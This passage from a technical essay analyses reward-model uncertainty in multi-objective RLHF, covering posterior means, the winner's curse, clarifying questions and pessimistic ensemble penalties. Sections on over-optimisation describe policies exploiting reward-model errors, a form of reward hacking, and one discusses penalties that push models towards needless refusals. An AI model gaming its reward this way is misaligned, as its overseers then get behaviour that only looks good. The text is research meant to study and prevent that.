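If the weights are fixed, or uncorrelated with the rewards, the covariance terms are zero, leaving the weighted sum of the mean scores. This sum doesn't depend on the variances of the scores or the covariances between objectives.

The KL penalty doesn't change this. Averaged over the uncertain rewards, the training objective for a policy π is

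E over y from π of (E[w·r(x, y)]) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty does not depend on the rewards, so averaging does not change it. For every β, the optimal policy is therefore proportional to π_ref · exp(E[w·r]/β), the same policy that training on the mean scores would produce.

For example, suppose A's helpfulness is exactly 2.0, but its harmlessness is equally likely to be 1.0 or 0.2. The weighted sums at equal weights are:

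| | If A's harmlessness is 1.0 | If A's harmlessness is 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Response B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A is equally likely to be better than B by 0.3 or worse by 0.1, so on average it is better by 0.1. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy favours A over B by a factor of 2.7, just as it would if thousands of labellers had confirmed A's expected reward of 0.6.

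Several published works contain parts of this argument. An appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) notes that planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the mean reward function. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a version for regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the true reward. It shows that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean also has the lowest expected regret, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) and *AETDICE* (2026) both explain that a linear weighting gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging. The extension to uncertain weights and a KL penalty is new, as are the numerical examples below unless a source is named.

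A Bayesian treatment can also lead to a value above the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the effective reward β log E[exp(r/β)] in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. It is never lower than the mean, and for A's combined score at β = 0.1 it is 1.43 instead of 1.3. They treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and average that probability instead of the reward. Because the exponential grows so quickly, the higher possible reward dominates the average. The mean is right for a different objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty.

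### Judging a response by its worse objective

The first premise fails if a good score on one objective can't make up for a bad score on another. Suppose the developer judges each response by the lower of its two scores. Response C has mean scores of (1, 1), with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. Response D scores exactly (0.8, 0.8). C is better on the point estimates, by 1 to 0.8.

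To find C's expected minimum, write the smaller of two numbers as half their sum minus half the gap between them. The sum averages 2. The difference between the two scores is normal with variance 2, so the gap averages 2/√π. The expected minimum is therefore

1 − 1/√π ≈ 0.44,

and D is much better. C isn't likely to be bad at any particular objective, but it has two chances to be bad at something.

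With independent errors, any standard deviation above 0.35 is enough to reverse the choice. If the errors have standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, C's expected minimum is 1 − √((1 − ρ)/π), which exceeds 0.8 only if ρ is above about 0.87. The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix can therefore change which response has the higher expected minimum, although they don't affect the expected weighted sum.

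A similar reversal appears in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), in an example that scores policies by the product of two objectives. One policy averages 1.5 per step on each objective, and another averages 1 on each. The first has the higher product of averages. But in any single episode it earns nothing on one of the objectives, so if the product is calculated per episode, it is always zero and the second policy is better. This example has random outcomes rather than an uncertain reward, but the mathematics is the same.

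So the developer must decide whether to apply the rule to each outcome or to averages over many outcomes. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends applying it to each outcome when the user's benefit comes from a single run, and to the averages when it comes from many. Its example of a non-linear rule is a required minimum on every objective. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, which is to apply the rule at every time step. This suits a designer who wants to penalise dangerous combinations at any moment. For a reward model that scores a whole response once, it is the same as applying the rule to each outcome.

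Now suppose one policy always gives answers like C, another always gives answers like D, and the developer cares only about the worse of two averages over 100 prompts. If C's errors are independent from prompt to prompt, the standard deviation of each average is 0.1 and the expected minimum is 0.94, so the first policy is again better. If the errors come from a misunderstanding that affects all 100 prompts equally, averaging doesn't reduce them and the expected minimum stays at 0.44. A developer who uses a non-linear rule therefore needs to know how large the errors are and which ones the prompts share.

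Non-linearity can favour variety over the safer option, for example when a user sees several answers and keeps the best. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) train a policy to maximise the expected reward of the best of n sampled answers, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the correct one. With one attempt, the policy succeeds half the time however it chooses between them. With two independent attempts, it still succeeds half the time if it always gives the same answer, but 75% of the time if it chooses each answer with probability one half.

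GX-Chen and colleagues also tested this on mathematics problems with eight simulated judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer. Their method handled the noise better than ordinary training or two pessimistic ways of combining the judges. It also did better on unseen competition problems, where they counted a problem as solved if any of several sampled answers was right. That measure suits a method trained to give varied answers, and it is less informative about a chatbot that gives one answer.

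### Weights and rewards that are wrong together

If the weights are uncertain but their errors are unrelated to the rewards, the developer can use the average weights. This can fail when the same unknown fact affects both the weights and the rewards.

Suppose the developer doesn't know whether most people who ask about explosives are students or are planning harm, and considers the two equally likely. If most are students, harmlessness deserves a weight of 0.2 and A's harmlessness is 1.0. If most are planning harm, harmlessness deserves a weight of 0.8 and A's harmlessness is 0.2. The average weight is still 0.5 and the average harmlessness is still 0.6, so using the averages gives A a sum of 1.3. But A's sum is 1.8 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, for an average of 1.18. B scores 1.2 in both cases and is now the better choice.

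The difference is the covariance term, −0.12. It is negative because A's harmlessness is low when harmlessness has the most weight. The developer can correct the error by averaging the weighted sums instead of multiplying the average weights by the average rewards. This still gives one number per response, so the error doesn't justify a general penalty for uncertainty. If the covariance were positive, the correction would raise A's score.

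Training methods can create such a correlation as well, as *Preference Orchestrator* does by deriving its weights from the learned scores.

### Disliking risk

A developer may also care about how badly things could go, even when the score is linear. Choosing A over B is a bet that gains 0.3 or loses 0.1 with equal probability. If the developer considers losses more than three times as important as gains of the same size, B is the right choice.

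*Inverse Reward Design* takes this approach. In its main experiment, a designer specifies a robot's rewards for grass, dirt and a target in a grid world but forgets that lava might exist. Since there was no lava in training, the designer's reward function provides almost no information about how bad lava is. The robot samples several reward functions consistent with the evidence and picks the path whose worst score among them is highest. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the designer's rewards literally.

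A risk-neutral robot would also have avoided the lava if the designer had started with a better prior, on which unfamiliar terrain is more often disastrous than useful, because lava's mean reward would then have been negative. That prior would also allow for exceptions. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that a risk-averse robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

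Another problem with worst-case scoring is that the result depends on where zero is set. If scores are measured relative to B, A scores either 0.3 or −0.1 and B always scores 0, so B wins because A's worst case is −0.1. If they are measured relative to A, B scores either −0.3 or 0.1 and A always scores 0, so A wins, even though the beliefs and the rule are the same. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore requires a reference point and considers three: the robot's initial state, its typical behaviour in training and the expected reward across trajectories. Preference data don't determine the zero of each prompt's scores, so anyone who applies this rule to a language model must also choose a reference point.

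Developers can also optimise for something between the average and the worst case. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) uses the k-of-N method, which samples N reward functions and optimises for the k of them under which the policy does worst. With 10 of 10 the policy is risk-neutral, and with 1 of 20 it is close to worst-case. The preference data does not determine k, because k expresses how much risk the developer will accept.

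Whether uncertainty matters also depends on which risk the developer is concerned about. The standard deviation of A's combined score is 0.2. If errors are independent across 10,000 prompts, the standard deviation of the average is 0.002, which a developer concerned with average performance can mostly ignore. If all 10,000 responses share the same error, the standard deviation of the average stays at 0.2. A developer worried about a single catastrophic answer can't rely on averaging in either case.

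### The winner's curse

I think this is too easy to overlook.

 The argument requires scores that are true posterior means, and ordinary reward-model scores usually aren't.

Suppose a system samples 16 equally good responses, scores each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the winner's score is about 1.77 higher than its true reward. Each score is right on average before selection, but choosing the highest score favours responses with large positive errors. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

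The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper on the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that with three options, the overestimate averages 0.85 when all three are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values.

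An inflated estimate doesn't always mean a bad decision. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is the optimistic estimate of value. If 16 responses are equally good, no choice among them is better than another. The choice gets worse when some scores are noisier than others, because a noisier score is more likely to rank first by luck.

In multi-objective alignment, selecting the highest-scoring response can distort the trade-off. Suppose a system chooses among 16 equally good responses, and the harmlessness scores have errors with standard deviation 0.3 while the helpfulness errors have standard deviation 0.1. If the system selects by the equally weighted sum of the two scores, it overstates the winner's harmlessness by 0.50 on average and its helpfulness by only 0.06, so the selected responses look much safer than they are.

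The KL penalty limits this effect but doesn't remove it. If many equally good responses have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy's average score is too high by σ²/β. With σ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the excess is 0.4.

Selecting the winner introduces no bias if the posterior means are correct, because each one is the expected true reward given the data, and the selection uses no other information. Suppose the true rewards of the 16 responses are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The winning raw score then averages 2.50. The correct posterior mean is half the raw score, so it averages 1.25 for the winner, which is also the winner's average true reward.

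This correction, called shrinkage, pulls each score towards the average for similar responses, and pulls harder when the score is noisier. Suppose A's raw harmlessness score is 0.6, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and the true harmlessness of full answers to hazardous questions averages 0, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior mean is then 0.3, which lowers A's weighted sum to 1.15, below B's. If such answers averaged 1.0 instead, the posterior mean would be 0.8 and A's lead would grow. Shrinkage can therefore raise a score, which a penalty for uncertainty never does.

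Fitted reward models seldom supply posterior means, because training usually finds one set of parameters that fits well without averaging over the alternatives. Regularisation, which pulls parameters towards zero, works somewhat like a prior, but developers usually choose its strength to improve predictive accuracy, not to reflect how harmless such answers tend to be. According to Hahami and colleagues, standard preference labels also treat a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike, which harms calibration. Averaging an ensemble comes closer to a posterior mean but does not remove errors that all the members share.

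Even an explicit prior can be wrong. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. In a later version, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that their shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. The Meta evaluations used randomised product experiments, where past results suggest a reasonable prior. A developer has much less evidence for choosing a prior when a policy starts producing a kind of response that nobody has labelled.

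The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that estimating the value of the best option, estimating the value of the selected option and minimising regret call for different corrections. A developer reporting how safe a trained model is may need a different estimate from one choosing between responses.

### When the system can ask

The remaining premise is that the system can't learn anything more before it chooses. In the earlier table, A's sum is equally likely to be 1.5 or 1.1, and B's is 1.2. Without further information, A is the best choice, with an average of 1.3. If the system could first find out A's sum, it would choose A when the sum is 1.5 and B when it is 1.1, for an average of (1.5 + 1.2)/2 = 1.35. The information raises the average by 0.05, so asking for it is worthwhile only if the burden of asking is less than that on the same scale.

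The value of asking depends on how uncertain the score is, even if the mean stays the same. If A's harmlessness were equally likely to be 1.8 or −0.6, its average sum would still be 1.3, but asking would be worth 0.25. A developer who kept only the mean scores couldn't tell these situations apart.

Less reliable answers improve the choice less. In the original case, suppose a reviewer says whether A's harmlessness is high or low and is right 80% of the time. A's expected sum is 1.42 after "high" and 1.18 after "low", which is slightly below B's. Choosing A after "high" and B after "low" gives an average of 1.31, only 0.01 more than always choosing A. If the reviewer is right less than 75% of the time, A remains the better choice after either answer, so the advice doesn't help.

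*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this reasoning to human oversight. A robot can act, switch itself off or let a human decide whether it should proceed. If U is the action's value to the human and switching off is worth zero, a perfectly rational human allows the action only when U is positive. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the robot's best choice without the human. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, and deferring can be worse than acting if the human makes many mistakes.

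Other researchers have used this idea to design procedures for asking questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer choose between a few candidate reward functions and updates its beliefs from the choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to generate several candidate questions. For each one, it calculates the expected reward of acting after the user's answer, then subtracts one penalty for asking and another for answering. It asks the question with the highest net value.

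Sometimes the system will learn more without asking. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that discovers the true reward only after a delay, and shows that the agent should trade expected reward against its ability to pursue a range of possible goals later. A system that starts with the guarded answer B can supply the details once the user's purpose is clear, but it can't withdraw A after giving it. B may therefore be the better first reply even though A has the higher expected score.

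A clarifying question is itself a response, so the developer could in principle go back to maximising the mean reward if the reward model scored such questions correctly. The correct score would include the value of the better answer that follows, which depends on how uncertain the system is. A reward model that scores only the text of the question can't account for that value, so training on its scores may discourage questions worth asking.

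## Penalising uncertain rewards, one by one or after they are combined

Few reward models produce true posterior means, and few training methods let the language model check a reward before it answers. Researchers who want to account for uncertainty have mostly used pessimism, which means scoring a response by a low but still plausible value of its reward. Pessimism would not help a risk-neutral developer with correct posterior means, but it might help a developer who dislikes risk or wants a rough correction for the winner's curse.

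With several objectives, the developer can lower each objective's score for its own uncertainty and then add the results, or add the scores first and lower the total for its uncertainty. The two procedures can rank the same responses differently, even with the same means, variances and weights.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of reducing an ensemble's scores to one number: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. In the earlier example, five ensemble members scored response A's harmlessness at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.6 and the lowest score is 0.2. The variance is 0.085, so the third rule gives 0.56 when λ = 0.5.

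The average isn't a pessimistic score, because one member that badly overrates a response can raise it enough for the policy to exploit the mistake. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. It needs no tuning, but it discards the other four scores. The variance penalty uses all five, but somebody has to choose its coefficient.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested the median and the average minus one standard deviation as well as the minimum, and found the minimum worse than the alternatives. The scores were kept centred near zero during training, because arbitrary constants in them would make medians and minimums meaningless.

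### The entropic effective reward

Hahami and colleagues show that all three of Coste's rules come from one formula. Let p be the developer's beliefs about a response's reward, and imagine an adversary who can replace p with another distribution Q. The adversary wants the expected reward to be low but pays a price for departing from p. The effective reward, meaning the single number that replaces the uncertain reward in training, is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

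r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, define Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / E_p[exp(−r/β)], which shifts the beliefs towards low rewards. Taking the logarithm of Q* and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it vanishes when Q equals Q*. The effective reward is therefore

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

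which financial mathematicians call the entropic risk measure. It is never higher than the mean.

If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance penalty keeps only the first two terms of a series. The next term is κ₃/(6β²), where κ₃ is the third central moment. This term lowers the score further if the distribution has a long lower tail.

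The average and the minimum are the two extremes. When β is very large, any departure from p costs too much, so the adversary leaves the beliefs alone and r̃ is the mean. When β is close to zero, departures are almost free and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score. For the five harmlessness scores, the formula and its Gaussian version give:

| β | −β log E[exp(−r/β)] | Mean − variance/(2β) |
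|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | −3.65 |

At β = 0.1 the Gaussian version is already below 0.2, the lowest score any member gave, so no reweighting of the five members could produce it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version as a default, because small ensembles estimate the later terms of the series very badly. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members, its typical sampling error is about 71% of its value.

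In the usual training objective, β weights the penalty for moving the policy away from the reference model. Here it also weights the penalty for moving the beliefs. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both for simplicity, and note that a developer could multiply the second penalty by a factor expressing the desired degree of pessimism.

The same paper contains the optimistic counterpart mentioned in the previous section, β log E[exp(r/β)]. For Gaussian rewards it equals μ + σ²/(2β), so it raises a score by as much as the pessimistic form lowers it. An ally replaces the adversary and shifts the beliefs towards high rewards, subject to the same penalty. If A's weighted sum is equally likely to be 1.5 or 1.1 and β = 0.1, the ally shifts the probability of 1.5 from 50% to 98%, and the effective reward is the 1.43 given earlier. The adversary shifts it to 2%, and the effective reward is 1.17,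 just below B's 1.2.

Maximising expected reward leaves the probability at 50%. The optimistic rule raises it because the rule is based on the assumption that the response was optimal, which would be evidence for a high reward. But choosing A does not affect whether its true reward is 1.5 or 1.1, so a developer who cares about the average result should not use this rule.

### Adding first or penalising first

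Hahami and colleagues consider one reward. The extension to several objectives below is new, as are its numerical examples.

A developer who trains on the weighted sum w·r can treat that sum as the uncertain reward in the formula. If the reward vector is jointly normal with means μ and covariance matrix C, the sum has mean w·μ and variance wᵀCw, the matrix form of the variance formula given earlier for two objectives. Adding first and then penalising therefore gives

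w·μ − wᵀCw/(2β).

Penalising each objective first and then adding gives

w·μ − (w₁C₁₁ + … + w_m C_mm)/(2β).

The second formula uses only the variances on the diagonal of C, so correlations between the errors have no effect on it.

Suppose β = 1, the weights are equal, and the scores are much less certain than before. A has means of (2.0, 0.6) for helpfulness and harmlessness and standard deviations of (0.4, 1.0). B has means of (1.2, 1.2), standard deviations of (0.3, 0.3) and independent errors. The effective rewards are:

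| | Response A | Response B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.300 | 1.200 | A |
| Add, then penalise; A's errors independent | 1.155 | 1.178 | B |
| Add, then penalise; A's errors correlated at −0.8 | 1.235 | 1.178 | A |
| Penalise each, then add; any correlation | 1.010 | 1.155 | B |

The errors in the helpfulness and harmlessness scores are plausibly negatively correlated here, because the developer may not know how much dangerous detail A contains. If A contains a lot, it is less harmless than estimated but more helpful. If it contains little, it is more harmless but less helpful. The errors therefore partly cancel in the sum, which makes the sum more certain than one would infer from the separate scores. A ranks first whenever the correlation is below about −0.23.

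Penalising each objective first ignores this cancellation, because the developer assumes the worst case for each objective separately, even when the two cases contradict each other. The developer lowers A's helpfulness as if the answer contained little detail, and lowers its harmlessness as if it contained a lot. If the developer adds the rewards before penalising, the worst case has to use the same assumptions for both objectives.

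For two objectives, penalising first produces a penalty that is larger by

w₁w₂ · Var(r₁ − r₂)/(2β),

which can't be negative. It is zero only if the two scores always have exactly the same error. Hölder's inequality extends the result to any number of objectives and to distributions that aren't normal: penalising first never gives a higher effective reward. In the example it isn't even the right answer for the worst possible correlation. If A's errors were perfectly positively correlated, adding first would still give 1.055, compared with 1.010.

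The gap can grow with the number of objectives. With ten equally weighted objectives whose errors are independent and equally large, penalising each reward before combining them makes the total penalty ten times as large as penalising the combined reward.

The ensemble minimum behaves the same way. In the earlier table of five members, averaging A's lowest helpfulness and lowest harmlessness scores gives 1.05, although no member's weighted sum is below 1.2.

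A developer could also multiply each score by its weight, then penalise the weighted scores separately. The penalties then use w₁²C₁₁ and w₂²C₂₂, and A scores 1.155, which is correct if the errors are independent. The total penalty is too large if the errors are negatively correlated and too small if they are positively correlated. At a correlation of +0.8, A's correct score would be 1.075.

Combining the rewards before penalising them doesn't require estimating the whole covariance matrix. If every ensemble member scores every objective, the developer can compute each member's weighted sum and take the variance of those sums. If helpfulness and harmlessness have separately trained ensembles, the developer can't do this. Using the standard deviations alone, the developer can only narrow A's effective reward to between 1.055 and 1.255. B's is 1.178, so either could be higher.

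Some developers may want harmlessness to be reliable whatever happens to helpfulness. A separate penalty on uncertain harmlessness rewards does not guarantee this, because the penalty is one term in a sum and enough extra helpfulness can outweigh it. These developers need a non-linear rule for combining the rewards, or a constraint on harmlessness.

No published experiment seems to have directly compared penalising rewards before and after they are added together. The case for adding first is therefore mathematical, and it depends on the developer caring about the weighted sum.

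### Experiments on over-optimisation

The experiments on pessimism test whether lowering uncertain scores improves a trained policy. They focus mainly on over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true reward falls.

To measure this, Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, to compute a true reward in place of human judgement. They had it label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels from different random seeds, optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them, and scored the results with the gold model.

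One test generated up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Compared with a single small reward model, all three ensemble rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the average did when the labels were noisy.

The other test used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to its starting point, eliminated the rest at a strength of 0.01 with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty alone prevented over-optimisation only at a strength of 0.2, twenty times as high, and performance suffered considerably.

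This design favours ensembles in one respect. The gold model both produced the labels and graded the results, so its mistakes could never count against the policy. With human labels, all five small models can learn the same labelling mistake.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources because its three output layers share one network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, ordinary PPO over-optimised the reward, and the shared ensemble counteracted this.

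Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, mixed an ordinary reward with a pessimistic one:

λ · (nominal objective) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case objective).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 0 it is fully worst-case. Their reward model has five heads on a shared Llama 3 network with eight billion parameters. Each head learns from a random fifth of the data and outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The nominal reward comes from the head with the smallest standard deviation, and the worst case from the lowest score. However, they train the standard deviations with the same kind of loss as one version of URM. This loss is lowest when the standard deviation is zero, however much the judgements vary, so the head with the smallest standard deviation may not be the most accurate.

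They trained policies for 800 steps and tested them on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. They report an average improvement of 2.42% over ordinary training at λ = 0.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 33.2% before training, 31.5% after ordinary training and 36.2% with the mixture.

Yan and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that purely worst-case training is too conservative. On the fifteen benchmarks scored by accuracy, the average was 62.8% before training, 63.0% after ordinary training, 64.1% at λ = 0.4 and 64.0% after purely worst-case training. Even the best mixture gained only 1.3 percentage points. These benchmarks also don't measure whether answers are helpful or harmless, which the reward model learned from its preference data.

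In another test, they replaced the rewards with random numbers and trained for 200 steps. Performance fell most with ordinary random rewards, less with the minimum of several random rewards, and least with a constant reward. The minimum varies less than a single random number, so it changes the policy less. Some of the benefit of a pessimistic reward may therefore come from changing the policy less rather than from identifying unreliable scores.

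Pessimism doesn't have to use an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model to be pessimistic, a method they call PET. At each step they sample several responses and select the one that the current reward model scores highest. They then adjust the reward model to reduce

(average score of selected responses − average score of reference responses) + κ · (prediction loss on the preference data).

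The first part lowers the scores of the responses the model currently favours. The second limits this, because lowering the score of a response that labellers clearly preferred would worsen the predictions. It does not protect responses without support in the data. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores has no effect, because only the difference from the reference responses' scores matters.

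Xu and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model then judged how often their summaries beat human-written ones:

| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe over-optimisation and the pessimistic one did not. But the best result with pessimism was only 0.6 points above the best without it. On these summaries, PET worked about as well as the KL penalty it replaced. PET did better at writing positive film reviews, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. That result is easier to trust because the model that scored the reviews had also produced the preference labels, so the score was the true reward.

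Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, reduce the influence of uncertain scores without subtracting anything from them. Their method, UARM, modifies group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of its group. A quantile reward model supplies an interval for each response, and held-out data sets the width so that the intervals contain the observed rating about 90% of the time. UARM converts the width into a noise variance n_i. It subtracts the average noise variance from the group's total variance to estimate the variance S of the true rewards, and then uses the training signal

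[S/(S + n_i)] · (r_i − group mean)/√S.

This is more like the shrinkage described in the previous section than a penalty. It pulls an uncertain response's score towards the group average from either side, so a low score moves up, whereas a variance penalty would lower it further.

An example that Pan and colleagues use to motivate UARM also shows that the method can still penalise a good answer. Four responses have an average score of 9.0. A good, brief answer scores 8.0, and a padded answer that confuses the reward model scores 20.0. Ordinary training gives them signals of −0.15 and +1.66. Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 4. UARM cuts the padded answer's signal to 0.38, but the good answer's signal falls slightly, to −0.20. The group mean is unweighted, so the unreliable 20.0 still raises it above the good answer's score.

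The reported results cover only reward prediction, although the abstract also claims less reward hacking and better alignment. For each method, Pan and colleagues took the half of the test responses with the most certain predictions and measured how much of the variation in ratings those predictions explained. UARM explained 54.3% on HelpSteer, 79.4% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work. UARM's intervals also include ordinary disagreement between raters, so it would reduce the influence of a controversial response even if the training data contained thousands like it.

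None of these experiments optimised several objectives at once. Coste and colleagues used one general preference score. Yan and colleagues pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data into a single reward. The Eisenstein, Xu and Pan studies each covered more than one quality, but in separate tasks or datasets. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which also builds reward uncertainty into policy training, surveys earlier uses of ensembles and lower confidence bounds but does not mention whether rewards are penalised before or after they are combined.

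### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can penalise only the errors on which its members disagree. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The expected variance across members is then (1 − ρ)σ², while the error in the average of n members has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With five members and ρ = 0.9, the variance between members is 0.10σ², but the error variance of their average is 0.92σ², so a penalty based on disagreement is too small. Adding members hardly helps, since even an infinite ensemble would leave an error variance of 0.90σ². If ρ were zero, the variance between members would be σ² and the error variance of the average only 0.20σ², so the penalty would be too large.

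Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much of this problem comes from shared pretraining. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times on human data, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully and writing factually consistent summaries. On ordinary test data, the 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

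The reward models disagreed much more on the responses that optimisation selected. On the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate each other's choices, and using larger models didn't remove this difference. Ensembles with varied pretraining gave better results than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models.

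Some errors remained even with varied pretraining. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Every ensemble member rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical defence of ensembles that assumes the reward models share no bias. They prove that if n reward models are independent and each is correct on average, training on their mean gives a true reward that approaches the best achievable one, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If all the models share a bias, their average converges to the biased reward instead. They acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic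 bias to future work.

Ensembles still help against the errors they can detect, and developers can make the ensemble members more varied. Yan and colleagues suggest combining reward models trained on different datasets with scores from other companies' language models. If the objectives have separate datasets and labellers, the errors in their rewards may also be less alike, though a shared pretrained network could still make them similar.

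### Excess caution

Penalising uncertainty also penalises unusual answers. If a new kind of answer is better than anything in the training data, the reward model's estimate for it will be uncertain, and a pessimistic policy will avoid it. *Inverse Reward Design* described the same problem with the example of a pot of gold, which a risk-averse agent would avoid if its designer had not anticipated it.

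Xu and colleagues' results show that two forms of caution can rule out good summaries that one form allows. With the pessimistic reward model, adding a KL penalty lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. The policy trained without the penalty had a KL divergence of 114.0 from the reference model, compared with 11.6 for the policy trained with it.

Yan and colleagues reply that overrating does more damage than underrating. A prompt usually has many acceptable answers, so a policy that misses one can find another, but it will keep producing an overrated answer once it finds one. They compared training on the lowest of the five heads' scores with training on the highest. The lowest gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks, the highest on three, and they tied on one. This supports pessimism over optimism, but it doesn't show how large the penalty should be.

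The reply is also weaker with several objectives. Suppose refusals are common in the harmlessness data and detailed answers are rare. A large uncertainty penalty on harmlessness then favours refusing, even where a detailed answer would be safe, and this reduces helpfulness. Penalising each objective before combining them makes this worse, because it penalises uncertainty that would have cancelled in the sum.

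### Choosing the coefficient

The rule λ = 1/(2β) seems to remove the need to choose a coefficient, but it does so only by using the same β for two separate decisions: how far the policy should move from its reference model and how cautious the developer should be about errors in the reward.

In the example with A and B, which response ranks higher depends heavily on β. If the developer adds the rewards before penalising uncertainty, and A's errors have a correlation of −0.8, A ranks above B only when β is above 0.43. If the errors are independent, β must be above 1.23. If the developer penalises each objective before adding, β must be above 2.45. At β = 0.1, a more typical setting, B ranks higher in all three cases.

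The implied penalties can be very large. Coste and colleagues' KL penalty of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best when they selected among sampled responses. The two procedures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances, and that using the theoretical value makes good calibration essential.

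The winner's curse, however, provides another argument for 1/(2β), one that doesn't involve an adversary. Suppose the scores of many equally good responses have independent normal errors with variance σ². Relative to responses whose scores are exact, the KL-penalised optimum then gives this group exp(σ²/(2β²)) times the probability it would have if its scores were exact too. With σ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this factor is 7.4. Subtracting σ²/(2β) from every score in the group removes exactly this excess.

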